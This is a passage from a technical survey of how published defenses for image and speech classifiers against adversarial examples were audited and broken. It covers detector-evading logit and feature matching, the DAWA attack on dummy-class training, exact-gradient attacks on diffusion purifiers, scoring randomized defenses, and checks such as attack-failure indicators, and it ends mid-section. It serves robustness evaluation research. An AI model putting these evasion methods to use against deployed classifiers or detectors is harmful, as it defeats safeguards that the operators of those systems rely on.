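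The original evaluation reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255. Logit matching fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the resulting images. A version of the detector that required more computation, combining ten kinds of noise and using thousands of noisy copies per image, caught 10%.

Matching the logits of the image itself doesn't guarantee that they will still match after noise is added, so the auditors added EOT to the matching loss. This also brought the noise term down to a normal level. Detection fell to 0%, which is below the detector's false-alarm rate on clean images. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had independently published a very similar attack in 2019.

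### Matching features and avoiding combined losses

The same idea works on the features in a network's internal layers, and it spares the attacker a separate loss term for the detector.

The generative classifiers rejected images with unusual class probabilities. The auditors first tried to make the probabilities look normal by minimizing the detector's own statistic, but this was slow and did not work. On CIFAR-10, the whole defense took its input from the features of a separate, pretrained network, so the auditors matched an image's features to those of a clean image from another class. This fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

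The detector in Turning a weakness into a strength applied both a noise test and a step test, and its original adaptive attack used four terms to pass them:

$$L=\lambda L_1+L_2+L_3+L_4$$

The first term of the objective was cross-entropy, to fool the classifier. The second kept the prediction stable under noise. The last two were meant to ensure that a single gradient step could change the prediction, one for steps towards any other class and one for steps towards a particular target. The second term conflicts with the last two, because moving an image away from the decision boundary makes its prediction more stable under noise but harder to change in one step. Only the first term had an adjustable weight, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that it dominated the other three. The last two terms also required BPDA.

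The attack that broke the defense did not combine the goals in a loss at all. It searched among blends of the clean image $x$ and a confident adversarial image $x'$:

$$x_\alpha=\alpha x'+(1-\alpha)x$$

The auditors first tried 1,000 values of $\alpha$ for each image. This took several minutes because the detector runs its own attack on every candidate. The search also sometimes missed a narrow range of values that worked, so they switched to a binary search. If an image passed the noise test but was too far from the boundary, they moved it closer. If it failed the noise test but passed the step test, they moved it farther away. If it failed both, they started again from a new adversarial example.

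This search cannot suffer from a mismatch between the loss and the detector, because it runs the detector itself on each candidate.

### Dummy classes and AutoAttack

A standard attack tool can also optimize the wrong objective. AutoAttack counts an attack as successful when any other class gets a higher logit than the correct one. This criterion works for an ordinary classifier, but it can fail when a defense changes what the classes mean.

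In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed DUCAT, a defense that pairs each original class with a dummy class, so a CIFAR-10 model has twenty classes instead of ten. After the network produces its output, the defense changes a prediction of "dummy dog" to "dog".

Wang and colleagues argued that ordinary adversarial training is too strict in requiring models to put clean and perturbed images of a dog in the same class. They trained models with four such methods, and the models consistently misclassified up to 40% of the adversarial images made from CIFAR-10. Their own method, DUCAT, uses what they call two-hot labels. The training label for a clean dog image puts most of its weight on "dog" and the rest on "dummy dog", while the label for a perturbed one does the reverse.

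They had also tried putting all the label weight on one class, which made clean and perturbed dogs entirely separate classes. That model did very well against ten-step PGD but failed against AutoAttack. The version with two-hot labels did much better against AutoAttack, which they took as evidence that it had learned real robustness. Adding it to standard adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 46.74% to 58.61% and clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81%. By their own estimate, the best robust accuracy had improved by only about 1% per year since 2018, so they should perhaps have been suspicious of a 12-point gain.

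Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, traced most of the gain to AutoAttack's objective. With $K$ original classes, let $z_{y+K}$ be the logit of the dummy class paired with $y$. AutoAttack aims for the first of these conditions, but fooling the defense requires the second:

$$z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i<0$$

$$\max(z_y,z_{y+K})-\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}}z_i<0$$

Suppose an image of a dog has logits of 6 for dog, 4 for dummy dog, and at most 3 for every other class. An attack lowers dog to 3 and raises dummy dog to 7. The left side of the first condition falls from 2 to −4, so the attack appears to have succeeded. But the left side of the second rises from 3 to 4, so the image has become harder to misclassify. An ordinary attack is most likely to go in this direction, because the model is trained to classify perturbed dogs as "dummy dog".

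DAWA attacks both classes of the pair at once. For each, it computes cross-entropy on logits divided by the gap between the two largest, $\tilde z=z/(z_{(1)}-z_{(2)})$, which prevents the rounding problems that extreme logits cause. It then maximizes a weighted sum:

$$L=\alpha\,\text{CE}(\tilde z,y)+(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(\tilde z,y+K),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y-z_{y+K})}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ favours whichever of the two classes has the higher logit. With fixed equal weights, the attack could increase this loss by moving probability from dog to dummy dog, which achieves nothing. DAWA recalculates $\alpha$ at every step, so the class that gains the probability becomes the main target. The constant $c$ sets how sharply the weight switches. Against DUCAT with standard adversarial training, the attack worked best with $c$ at about 2 and was less effective at $c=100$, where the switch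 is almost instant.

The table compares robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The first results column, from Wang and colleagues, shows each training method without dummy classes. The last two columns come from Yu and colleagues, who ran DAWA for 100 steps and then a longer version that also targets each wrong class.

| Data and training method | AutoAttack, no dummy classes | AutoAttack, with DUCAT | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
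|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 46.74% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency training | 47.72% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, standard adversarial training | 25.02% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.00% | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, consistency training | 25.39% | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

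In all six cases, the model with dummy classes was less robust than a model trained the same way without them. The first model lost about 17 points of robust accuracy and gained 6 points of clean accuracy, so DUCAT did not remove the trade-off between the two, contrary to Wang and colleagues' claim. A chart in Yu and colleagues' paper gives slightly different figures for that model, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the longer attack, but the conclusion is the same.

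RobustBench's rules might not have excluded such a model from the leaderboard, because the model has usable gradients, makes no random choices and runs no optimization loop while classifying.

Levi and Kontorovich (2024) had already described the problem in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, which also gave every class an adversarial twin and merged each pair after classification. They warned that an untargeted attack could end up in the correct class's twin. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 50.31% when the attack ignored the merging step and 40.08% when it included it. They called an attacker with this much access unrealistic but still used the lower figure as their main result. They also reported that ordinary adversarial training was more robust, at 51.52%, but had lower clean accuracy, at 85.10% compared with 95.01% for their method.

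Matching attacks were much weaker against their defense, which kept 84.5% accuracy under logit matching and 86.8% under feature matching. However, they describe the logit attack as comparing each adversarial image with its own clean original, whereas the attack on The Odds are Odd imitated a clean image from another class. The low success rate may therefore be poor evidence of how well the defense resists the stronger form of the attack.

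The 10-point drop under AutoAttack suggests that the tool can test these defenses if it is given one score per pair of classes, such as the higher of the two logits, because its usual objective is then the correct one. Yu and colleagues did not include this test in their comparison, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 58.61% to 29.52% required a new attack.

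## Attacks that mishandle randomness, preprocessing or test-time computation

Some defenses repair the image, draw random numbers, or solve a small optimization problem before producing an output. An attacker who omits one of these steps, or approximates it badly, is attacking a different model from the deployed one, so the attack can fail even with a consistent loss and plenty of steps.

### Three defenses from the 2020 audit

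The sparse Fourier defense is designed for attacks that change only a few pixels, each by any amount. It splits an image into wave patterns, keeps only the strongest ones, and rebuilds the image from them before classifying it. Its developers attacked the classifier without this compression step, then compressed the finished adversarial examples and found that they no longer worked. They claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits with 55 changed pixels.

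Tramèr and colleagues doubted the claim before running any attack, because an earlier study had found that changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a digit differently. When they attacked the compression and the network together, they needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended model. The defense may be weaker still, because they did not target each wrong class in turn, which would have taken ten times as long but found smaller changes.

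Mixup inference blends the input $x$ with other images $s_k$ and averages the network's logits $z$ over the blends:

$$\hat z(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}z\big(0.6\,x+0.4\,s_k\big)$$

The version the auditors tested draws 15 random images that the model assigns to other classes. Blending the input with one of them shrinks a perturbation of 8 brightness levels to 4.8, and the defense's developers hoped that moving the input so far towards another image would also disrupt the perturbation's effect.

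Their adaptive attack ran PGD several times on the same image and averaged the finished perturbations, when it should have averaged the gradients before each step. Suppose three random draws give gradients of 5, −1 and −1 for one brightness value. The average is 1, so raising the value helps the attacker overall. But three separate attacks that each follow the sign of one of these gradients up to a perturbation limit of 8 end at +8, −8 and −8. Averaging those results gives about −2.7, which lowers the value instead.

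The auditors instead computed the gradient through all 15 blends at every step, which reduced accuracy from about 57% to 43.9% and left the defense with almost no benefit. The original results contained a warning sign, since the adaptive attack did only slightly better than an attack that ignored the defense, which left accuracy at 63.4%.

ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its developers attacked it using BPDA, treating the preprocessing as the identity function on the backward pass, but computed each gradient from a single random deletion. They restarted the attack several times, but restarts don't help much if every step follows a noisy gradient. Averaging the gradient over 40 deletions per step (EOT) reduced accuracy from 35% to 15%.

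The developers had also used the weak attack, without averaging, for adversarial training, so the network probably never saw the worst perturbations. That would explain why the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone.

The auditors also checked whether the identity was a reasonable stand-in. On CIFAR-10, the reconstruction method barely restored the deleted pixels, so its output was much like the damaged image. Even so, an attack that used BPDA only for the reconstruction and exact gradients for the deletion worked slightly worse than one that used the identity for both.

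### Diffusion purification

The most prominent later defense of this kind is diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean the input. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a defense called DiffPure, which takes a possibly attacked image $x_a$ and first adds random noise to it:

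$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

This is the forward process, and $t^*$ sets how far it runs. In the reverse process, the diffusion model removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

With a common noise schedule of 1,000 steps, running the first 100 gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.90. The noise then has a standard deviation of roughly 40 brightness levels, five times the attacker's usual limit of 8. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images grow more alike as noise is added, so enough noise should obscure the perturbation. Too much noise also obscures the object in the image, so $t^*$ has to stay fairly small.

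The defense works with an existing classifier and does not require choosing an attack to train against. Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy up to 5.44 points above adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.68 points on ImageNet, both under AutoAttack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 70.64%.

### Why the gradients are expensive

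To attack the whole defense, PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the original image. The chain rule gives it one denoising step at a time. If a step turns $x_t$ into $x_{t-1}$, then

$$\nabla_{x_t}L=\left(\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x_{t-1}}L$$

Each step runs a large neural network, and standard software stores all of that network's intermediate values until it has computed the gradient, so memory use grows with the number of steps. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that only five steps of a model for 256-by-256-pixel images take up to 25 gigabytes of memory.

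Researchers have tried four ways around this:

- BPDA with the identity function skips the purifier on the backward pass. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this works fairly well for blurring or JPEG compression, which leave an image much as it was. It works badly for diffusion, which makes large changes even to clean images.
- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, solves a second equation that retraces the denoising path and computes the gradient along the way. It needs little memory and is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.
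- A surrogate process removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, so that the gradient fits in memory. The attacker computes perturbations on this shorter version and tests them on the full defense.
- Checkpointing stores only the image after each step and recomputes the network's internal values when they are needed. The gradient is exact if the code is correct, and the price is extra computing time.

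Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, compared several of these on CIFAR-10. They could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes of memory, so they used the surrogate process for longer defenses. Their attack ran 200 PGD steps and averaged gradients over 20 random draws at each step. The table compares it with the older methods at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

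| Defense | BPDA | Adjoint method | Surrogate or direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| GDMP: diffusion, guided to stay close to the input | 75.59% | – | 24.06% |
| ADP: an earlier purifier that also adds and removes noise | 66.91% | – | 33.48% |
| DISCO: a network that predicts each pixel's clean colour | 47.18% | – | 0.00% |

Surrogate gradients are approximate, so these figures could still have been too high. *ADBM* (2024) attacked DiffPure with exact gradients, computed using checkpointing, and measured 45.83%, only about a point lower.

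Lee and Kim's results also count against GDMP's guidance, which pulls the image back towards the input during denoising and so preserves the perturbation along with the picture. Under BPDA, guidance seemed to make no difference, with accuracy between 74% and 76% in every version. Under the better attack, accuracy was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with the original guidance, and 6.88% with another kind.

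The other choice was to combine purification with adversarial training, which had seemed to help when attacks used the adjoint method. One adversarially trained model kept 69.03% accuracy alone and 58.24% with purification in front of it. Lee and Kim's improved purifier kept 55.82% on CIFAR-10, also below the best adversarially trained networks of the same size. On ImageNet, it beat the three adversarially trained models they compared it with.

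### Errors in exact gradients

By 2024, several groups had switched to checkpointing. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) examined the available code and found problems in every implementation. Some errors were tiny in themselves. For example, a widely used library rounds the times at which it runs the denoising network, and code that ignored this could recompute a step at a slightly different time from the original. Recomputing a step with fresh noise can also distort the gradients of guided defenses.

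Researchers also averaged gradients over too few random draws, because AutoAttack's standard code purifies copies of an input one after another, which is slow. Kassis and colleagues purified the copies in parallel and could average up to 128 gradients on CIFAR-10. The small number of draws may partly explain why Lee and Kim found AutoAttack much weaker than PGD against DiffPure, with robust accuracy of 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD.

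Kassis and colleagues ran a 10-step attack with corrected code and purified each finished image once. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 48.05%, from 62.11% in an earlier checkpointing study, and GDMP's fell to 19.53%, from 24.53%. The DiffPure result shows that the earlier code was faulty, but Lee and Kim had already reached 46.84% with an approximate gradient and 200 steps, so on this measure the newer work mostly confirms their estimate.

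MimicDiffusion is the clearest case of a broken gradient. It starts from pure noise, so the input affects the result only through guidance, which is itself a gradient. An attacker has to differentiate that gradient again, which standard software doesn't do by default. The original evaluation lacked a meaningful gradient and reported 92.67% robust accuracy. Restoring the missing gradient path reduced accuracy to 25.78% when the answer was decided by a vote over 128 purified copies, and to 2.73% when a single wrong copy counted as a failure.

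Kassis and colleagues also tested two attacks that other researchers had designed for diffusion purification. With correct gradients, neither did clearly better than the ordinary attack, and one did much worse against GDMP. In the 2020 audit, simple attacks on the whole defense also usually beat elaborate ones.

### Does purification remove the perturbation?

Nie and colleagues argued that the defense works because noise masks the perturbation and the diffusion model then restores a natural image. Their proof compares the distributions of clean and attacked images after noise is added, but it does not rule out that an attacker could find a perturbation that survives. Kassis and colleagues argue that accurate gradients let the attacker target the diffusion model itself, which can be fooled like any other neural network.

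*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested the explanation by giving the attacker the exact random numbers that the defense would use. The purifiers had little ability to remove perturbations, so most of their apparent robustness came from the attacker not knowing the noise. The test helps diagnose the defense but isn't a fair attack, since a defender in the white-box setting may draw fresh random numbers and keep them secret. Still, the result suggests that an attacker who can average over enough draws, or try often enough, will succeed.

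Kassis and colleagues used an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels, which noise does not easily hide. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with voting. However, the attack limits a measure of visible difference instead of the ℓ∞ distance, so it doesn't refute an ℓ∞ claim. It also reduced an adversarially trained model's accuracy to 0.78%. The attack does count against Nie and colleagues' claim that purification protects against unanticipated kinds of attack, which they had presented as one of its main advantages.

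Developers of newer purifiers have responded to parts of this criticism. *TARO* (2026) includes the smooth attack in its tests. Two standard diffusion defenses score 0.0% against it, and the new defense scores substantially higher. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defenses and uses PGD with 200 steps, 20 random draws and exact gradients. These tests are better than the ones DiffPure had in 2022, but the developers are still testing their own defenses.

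The amount of computation required makes independent checks less likely. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack took two days on two data-centre graphics processors, even though the purifier had only nine denoising steps. Worst-case accuracy under the attack was 14.1%. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) provides checkpointing for diffusion and related purifiers, which solves the memory problem but not the problem of long running times.

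### Defenses that adapt at test time

Diffusion purifiers are among the defenses that perform extra computation on each input. Some of these defenses alter the image until it meets a criterion, and others adjust the network's parameters or internal activations. Croce, Gowal and colleagues audited nine of them in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). They also measured the robustness of each defense's base model, which is the same classifier without the adaptation. This comparison matters because five of the nine base models were already robust from adversarial training.

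The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where the limit is 2/255. "Slowdown" is the time per answer relative to the base model's.

| Defense and idea | Slowdown | Reported | After the audit | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF: pass features through a differential equation with stable end points | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Closed-loop control: correct the activations in each layer | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
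| HD: alter the image to raise the loss for all classes together | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversaries: increase confidence in the model's first answer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Self-supervised purification: make predictions on two altered copies agree | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| ATLD+: alter the image until a second network takes it for a clean one | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
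| AID-purifier: lower a detector's estimate that the image is adversarial | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Natural supervision: restore the usual similarity between altered copies | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| ADP: add noise and remove it, averaging ten runs | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

None of the five defenses with a robust base model improved on it, and four scored lower. Some of these losses are only one or two points on about 1,000 images, and HD made almost no difference on two other base models, so I would not conclude that all four do harm. AID-purifier's loss of 5.5 points is stronger evidence of harm.

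The other four did beat their base models, which had little or no robustness. Only ADP's gain was large, at nearly 34 points, and Lee and Kim's separate attack gave almost the same figure, 33.48%. ADP is still much less robust than ordinary adversarial training, and it takes 176 times as long as its base model to classify an image.

No single attack worked on all nine defenses. ADP's original evaluation had used BPDA in place of the real gradient, although every step of the defense was differentiable. The auditors computed the real gradient and averaged it over 200 random draws. For closed-loop control, its developers had argued that adaptive attacks were infeasible because nobody could differentiate through the defense's optimization. The auditors let the defense compute its corrections, treated them as constants, and took the gradient of the final pass through the network. In their own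 reproduction of the defense, the original attack left 34.5% accuracy. This crude approximation reduced it to 9.5%, and Auto-PGD then lowered it to 5.6%.

Self-supervised purification, which changes the image in several small steps, needed a different approximation. The auditors averaged the gradients at the intermediate images instead of using only the gradient at the last image, so the attack pushed the images at every step towards misclassification.

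Anti-adversaries could not have worked, even in principle, because the method only makes the model more confident in its existing predictions. Apart from rare numerical errors, the predictions themselves don't change. The extra confidence flattens the loss, which misleads any attack that relies on gradients or scores. The auditors used RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, and measured a robust accuracy of 66.6% both with and without the defense.

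Several of the original evaluations attacked the base model and transferred the results to the full defense. This can be a useful test, but by default AutoAttack returns the original, unperturbed image when it fails to fool the base model. A robust base model resists most attacks, so most of the "adversarial examples" in these transfer tests were clean images. SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% when AutoAttack's default output was transferred, and 52.2% when the highest-loss perturbations were transferred, whether or not they had fooled the base model.

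Croce and colleagues still consider test-time adaptation promising, and suggest that extra computation could be an advantage if attackers need even more of it than defenders. They ask researchers to weigh any gain in robustness against that computation. By this standard, a defense that takes 407 times as long as its base model without being more robust is worse than that model.

### Scoring a defense that gives different answers

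A deterministic model either resists a particular perturbed image or does not. A randomized one may classify the same image correctly nine times and fail the tenth. If it fails with probability $q$ on each independent draw, an attacker who submits the image $N$ times succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $q=0.1$, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 65% of the time. Robust accuracy therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, which most threat models don't specify.

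Most early evaluations of diffusion purifiers tested each final adversarial image with a single purification. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) objected in *DiffHammer* that an attacker can resubmit the same image, and proposed counting the defense as broken on an image if any of $N$ purifications leads to a wrong answer. They usually set $N$ to 10, by analogy with a login system that locks a user out after repeated failures. Kassis and colleagues point out that senders of spam or phishing messages face no such limit.

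Athalye and colleagues had used the opposite rule in 2018 for the defense that resizes and pads images, counting an attack as successful only if it worked in all ten trials. If a perturbed image is misclassified on half of all random draws, the attack will almost certainly count as a success when one trial in ten is enough, and as a failure when all ten must succeed. The defense's accuracy fell to 0% even under the stricter rule, which shows that it is broken, whereas low accuracy under the lenient rule may partly reflect unlucky random draws.

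Kassis and colleagues propose a middle course, in which the defender classifies several purified copies and takes a majority vote. This changes the defense as well as the score. A vote corrects occasional errors, so the attacker has to find a perturbation that fools most of the copies. Their results on CIFAR-10 with ten copies show how much the score and the gradient each contribute:

| Defense | Gradient | Any of ten wrong counts as a failure | Majority vote |
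|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure | Exact | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP | Exact | 7.03% | 16.80% |

The 17.19% figure should be read with care because the attack gets many chances to succeed. It checks ten purifications after each of up to 100 steps and stops at the first error, so an image can face as many as 1,000 random draws. If each draw had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an error, an image that faced all 1,000 would still count as broken 63% of the time. The score is reasonable for a system that lets attackers try indefinitely, but harsh for one that locks them out after ten attempts. The majority vote is less sensitive to luck, and under it the exact gradient still gives an estimate for DiffPure almost 33 points lower than BPDA does.

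Accuracy averaged over all images and random draws also does not determine how well a defense withstands repeated attempts. An average of 50% could mean that half the images always fail, or that every image fails half the time. An attacker with unlimited attempts would leave 50% accuracy in the first case and 0% in the second.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding randomness where possible and otherwise also testing a deterministic version of the defense. Tramèr and colleagues tested such a version of the generative classifiers in their 2020 audit. On handwritten digits, their attacks fooled the randomized model only 90% of the time, which could be mistaken for slight robustness, but the model also misclassified 10% of clean digits because of its random sampling. When they fixed the random numbers, the attack succeeded every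 time and clean accuracy did not change.

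## Checks that reveal a failed evaluation

Some of the defenses that auditors broke, such as the error-correcting codes, had published figures that could not have been right. A careful reader could have noticed this without designing a new attack. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a list of checks that help authors and reviewers catch such errors. They knew of several flawed evaluations that each check would have exposed.

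### The 2019 guidelines

Doubling the number of attack steps should not cause many more images to be misclassified. If it does, the attack had not converged, and the reported accuracy depends on the number of steps used. Few realistic threat models allow an attacker 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. On CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, gradient attacks generally converge within 1,000 steps, though some have needed a million, and black-box attacks can require more than 100,000 queries.

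An attack can also pass this check because it is stuck. If the gradient is zero, the image stays where it started, and 2,000 steps achieve no more than 20. PGD also levelled off against the ensemble diversity defense while the measured accuracy was still well above its true value.

Raising the perturbation limit should lower accuracy, because the larger limit permits every change that the smaller one does. If accuracy rises, the attack is missing adversarial examples that it found at the smaller limit. Some combinations of accuracy and perturbation are also impossible for any model. Accuracy can't beat random guessing at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, where every image can become the same grey square. On handwritten digits, the median ℓ2 distance between a digit and the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9, so a claim of robustness beyond that distance cannot be true. Similar reasoning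 made auditors doubt the sparse Fourier defense before they attacked it. But accuracy that falls as the limit grows is only weak evidence of a good attack, since a poor attack also lowers accuracy more at larger limits.

If an attacker can change an image without limit, accuracy must fall to 0%, because the attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) applied this check to networks that read marks on ballots. One network kept 16% accuracy under a version of PGD with momentum, even though the attack could set every pixel to any value. In another setting, a single-step attack reduced accuracy to 0%, but none of the multi-step attacks did. The researchers took this as evidence of gradient masking and then refined Auto-PGD.

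However, an attack's success without a perturbation limit is weak evidence that it works within the limit a paper claims. An unlimited attack has a huge number of adversarial examples to find, so it may succeed every time and still miss the few that exist within 8/255.

Gradient attacks should beat black-box attacks, because a white-box attacker can always ignore the gradient and run a black-box attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because there should be very few images that only the black-box attack breaks. They also suggest trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on about a hundred images. If random search finds an adversarial example that PGD missed, PGD needs improvement.

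A black-box attack that does worse than PGD is less informative than one that does better, since PGD may look strong only because the black-box attack failed. Randomized defenses defeat most black-box attacks, and attacks that need the model's confidence scores can fail if the defense hides small changes in those scores.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) used these checks on published models and found warning signs in two variants of adversarial training. Unlimited PGD did not reduce the accuracy of Adversarial Interpolation to 0%. Both it and Feature Scatter were also much more accurate under a single-step attack than under AutoAttack.

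Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect some useless defenses to pass every check, and they note that some of the strongest defenses of the time, such as the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, would fail at least one.

### An unlimited attack on a speech detector

One of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 audit failed the unlimited-perturbation check in its own paper. The defense protects speech recognition using temporal dependency, the way each part of a spoken sentence relates to what came before. Its detector transcribes the beginning of a recording separately and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. If someone says "turn on the kitchen light", the first half of the recording should give something like "turn on the". An adversarial recording that hides the command "open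 the front door" may depend on the whole perturbation, so its first half may give a different text. If it does, the detector rejects the recording.

The defense's developers tried an adaptive attack, which failed even when they put no limit on distortion. The attack must have been faulty, because a solution exists when distortion is unlimited. An attacker can replace the recording with a genuine one of somebody saying "open the front door", and the transcript of its first half will match the corresponding part of the full transcript.

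After Tramèr and colleagues corrected the attack, it succeeded every time. The detector raised the median distortion the attack needed by only about 12%, from 41 to 46. According to their summary, the successful attack needed changes to both the objective and the optimization method, and it targeted the whole defense. The failed check had revealed a problem without identifying which of these to change.

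### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned this sort of diagnosis into software that monitors an attack as it runs. They defined six indicators, each with a suggested repair:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by at least 10% on average within a tiny distance of the image | Average over many nearby points or random draws (EOT) |
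| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns an image that the model classifies correctly | Keep the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | The loss is still improving near the end | More steps or a different step size |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the stand-in model but not the real defense | Include every part of the defense in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails with no perturbation limit | Change the loss |

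To detect unstable predictions, the software measures the loss $L_0$ at the image and the losses $L_i$ at $s=100$ random points very close to it:

$$V(x)=\min\Big(\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}\Big|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\Big|,\ 1\Big)$$

An adversarially trained network had an average $V$ of 0.0006, and k-Winners Take All had 0.41, so the 10% threshold separates them easily.

For incomplete optimization, let $\hat L^{(i)}$ be the best loss found by step $i$ of an attack with $n$ steps. The software compares the improvement over the last ten steps with the improvement over the whole run:

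$$D(x)=\frac{\big|\hat L^{(n)}-\hat L^{(n-10)}\big|}{\max_i\hat L^{(i)}-\min_i\hat L^{(i)}}$$

In this formulation the attacker minimizes the loss. If the best loss falls from 8 to 2 during the attack, including a drop of 0.3 in the last ten steps, $D$ is 0.3/6, or 5%. This is above the 1% threshold, so the attack should run longer.

All four of the most widely used attack libraries had a programming error called silent success, in which PGD returned its last image even if an earlier one had fooled the model. On the k-Winners Take All defense, this error hid a successful attack on 23% of the test images.

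Pintor and colleagues re-tested seven defenses on 100 images each. They reproduced the original attack, noted which indicators it triggered, and applied the repairs:

| Defense and idea | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, repaired attack | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation: train the network to give extreme outputs | 95% | 1% | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure |
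| k-Winners Take All | 67% | 9% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure |
| Input transformations: alter the image at random | 32% | 0% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure |
| Turning a weakness into a strength (one of its detectors) | 77% | 1% | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure |
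| JPEG compression, with a layer that misleads gradients | 74% | 1% | Transfer failure |
| Deep neural rejection: add a class for suspicious inputs | 75% | 3% | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure |

Nobody had broken deep neural rejection before, and four of its developers were among Pintor's coauthors, so the re-evaluation was partly a correction of their own work. Two control models, an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, triggered no indicators under a standard PGD attack.

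These results are encouraging, but Pintor and colleagues chose most of the defenses because their evaluations were known to be wrong, and they set the thresholds using the same models. The result for ensemble diversity is also less informative because the original attack had only ten steps. The last ten steps were therefore the whole attack, and $D$ would have been 1 whether or not the attack had converged.

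The indicator for unconstrained attacks is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six published models reputed to be robust, and it triggered this indicator on all of them. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. However, a single failure among ten images is enough to trigger the indicator, and they did not build a better attack to check whether the accuracy estimates were too high. An attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still give a good estimate at 8/255. The warning is more serious for the model on which the unconstrained attack failed for all ten images than for the others, where it failed for two to five.

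The software can automate simple repairs, such as adding more steps or keeping a better record of the best image, but someone still has to design a new loss or work out how to attack every part of a defense.

### Planting adversarial examples

The 2019 guidelines also suggested testing any new attack on a deliberately insecure model. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) developed this into a formal test. The test changes the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists for each image, then checks whether the attack used to evaluate the defense finds one. It is called the binarization test because the modified model has only two classes.

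The test keeps the whole network except its last layer, which turns the network's features into class scores. For each clean image $x$, it draws two sets of random perturbed copies:

$$\mathcal X_{\text{inner}}=\{\hat x: d(x,\hat x)<\xi\varepsilon\},\qquad \mathcal X_{\text{boundary}}=\{\hat x: d(x,\hat x)=\varepsilon\}$$

Here $d$ is the distance, $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation limit, and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1. With a limit of 8 brightness levels and $\xi=0.75$, the inner copies change every value by less than 6, and the boundary copies change at least one value by exactly 8.

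The remaining steps are:

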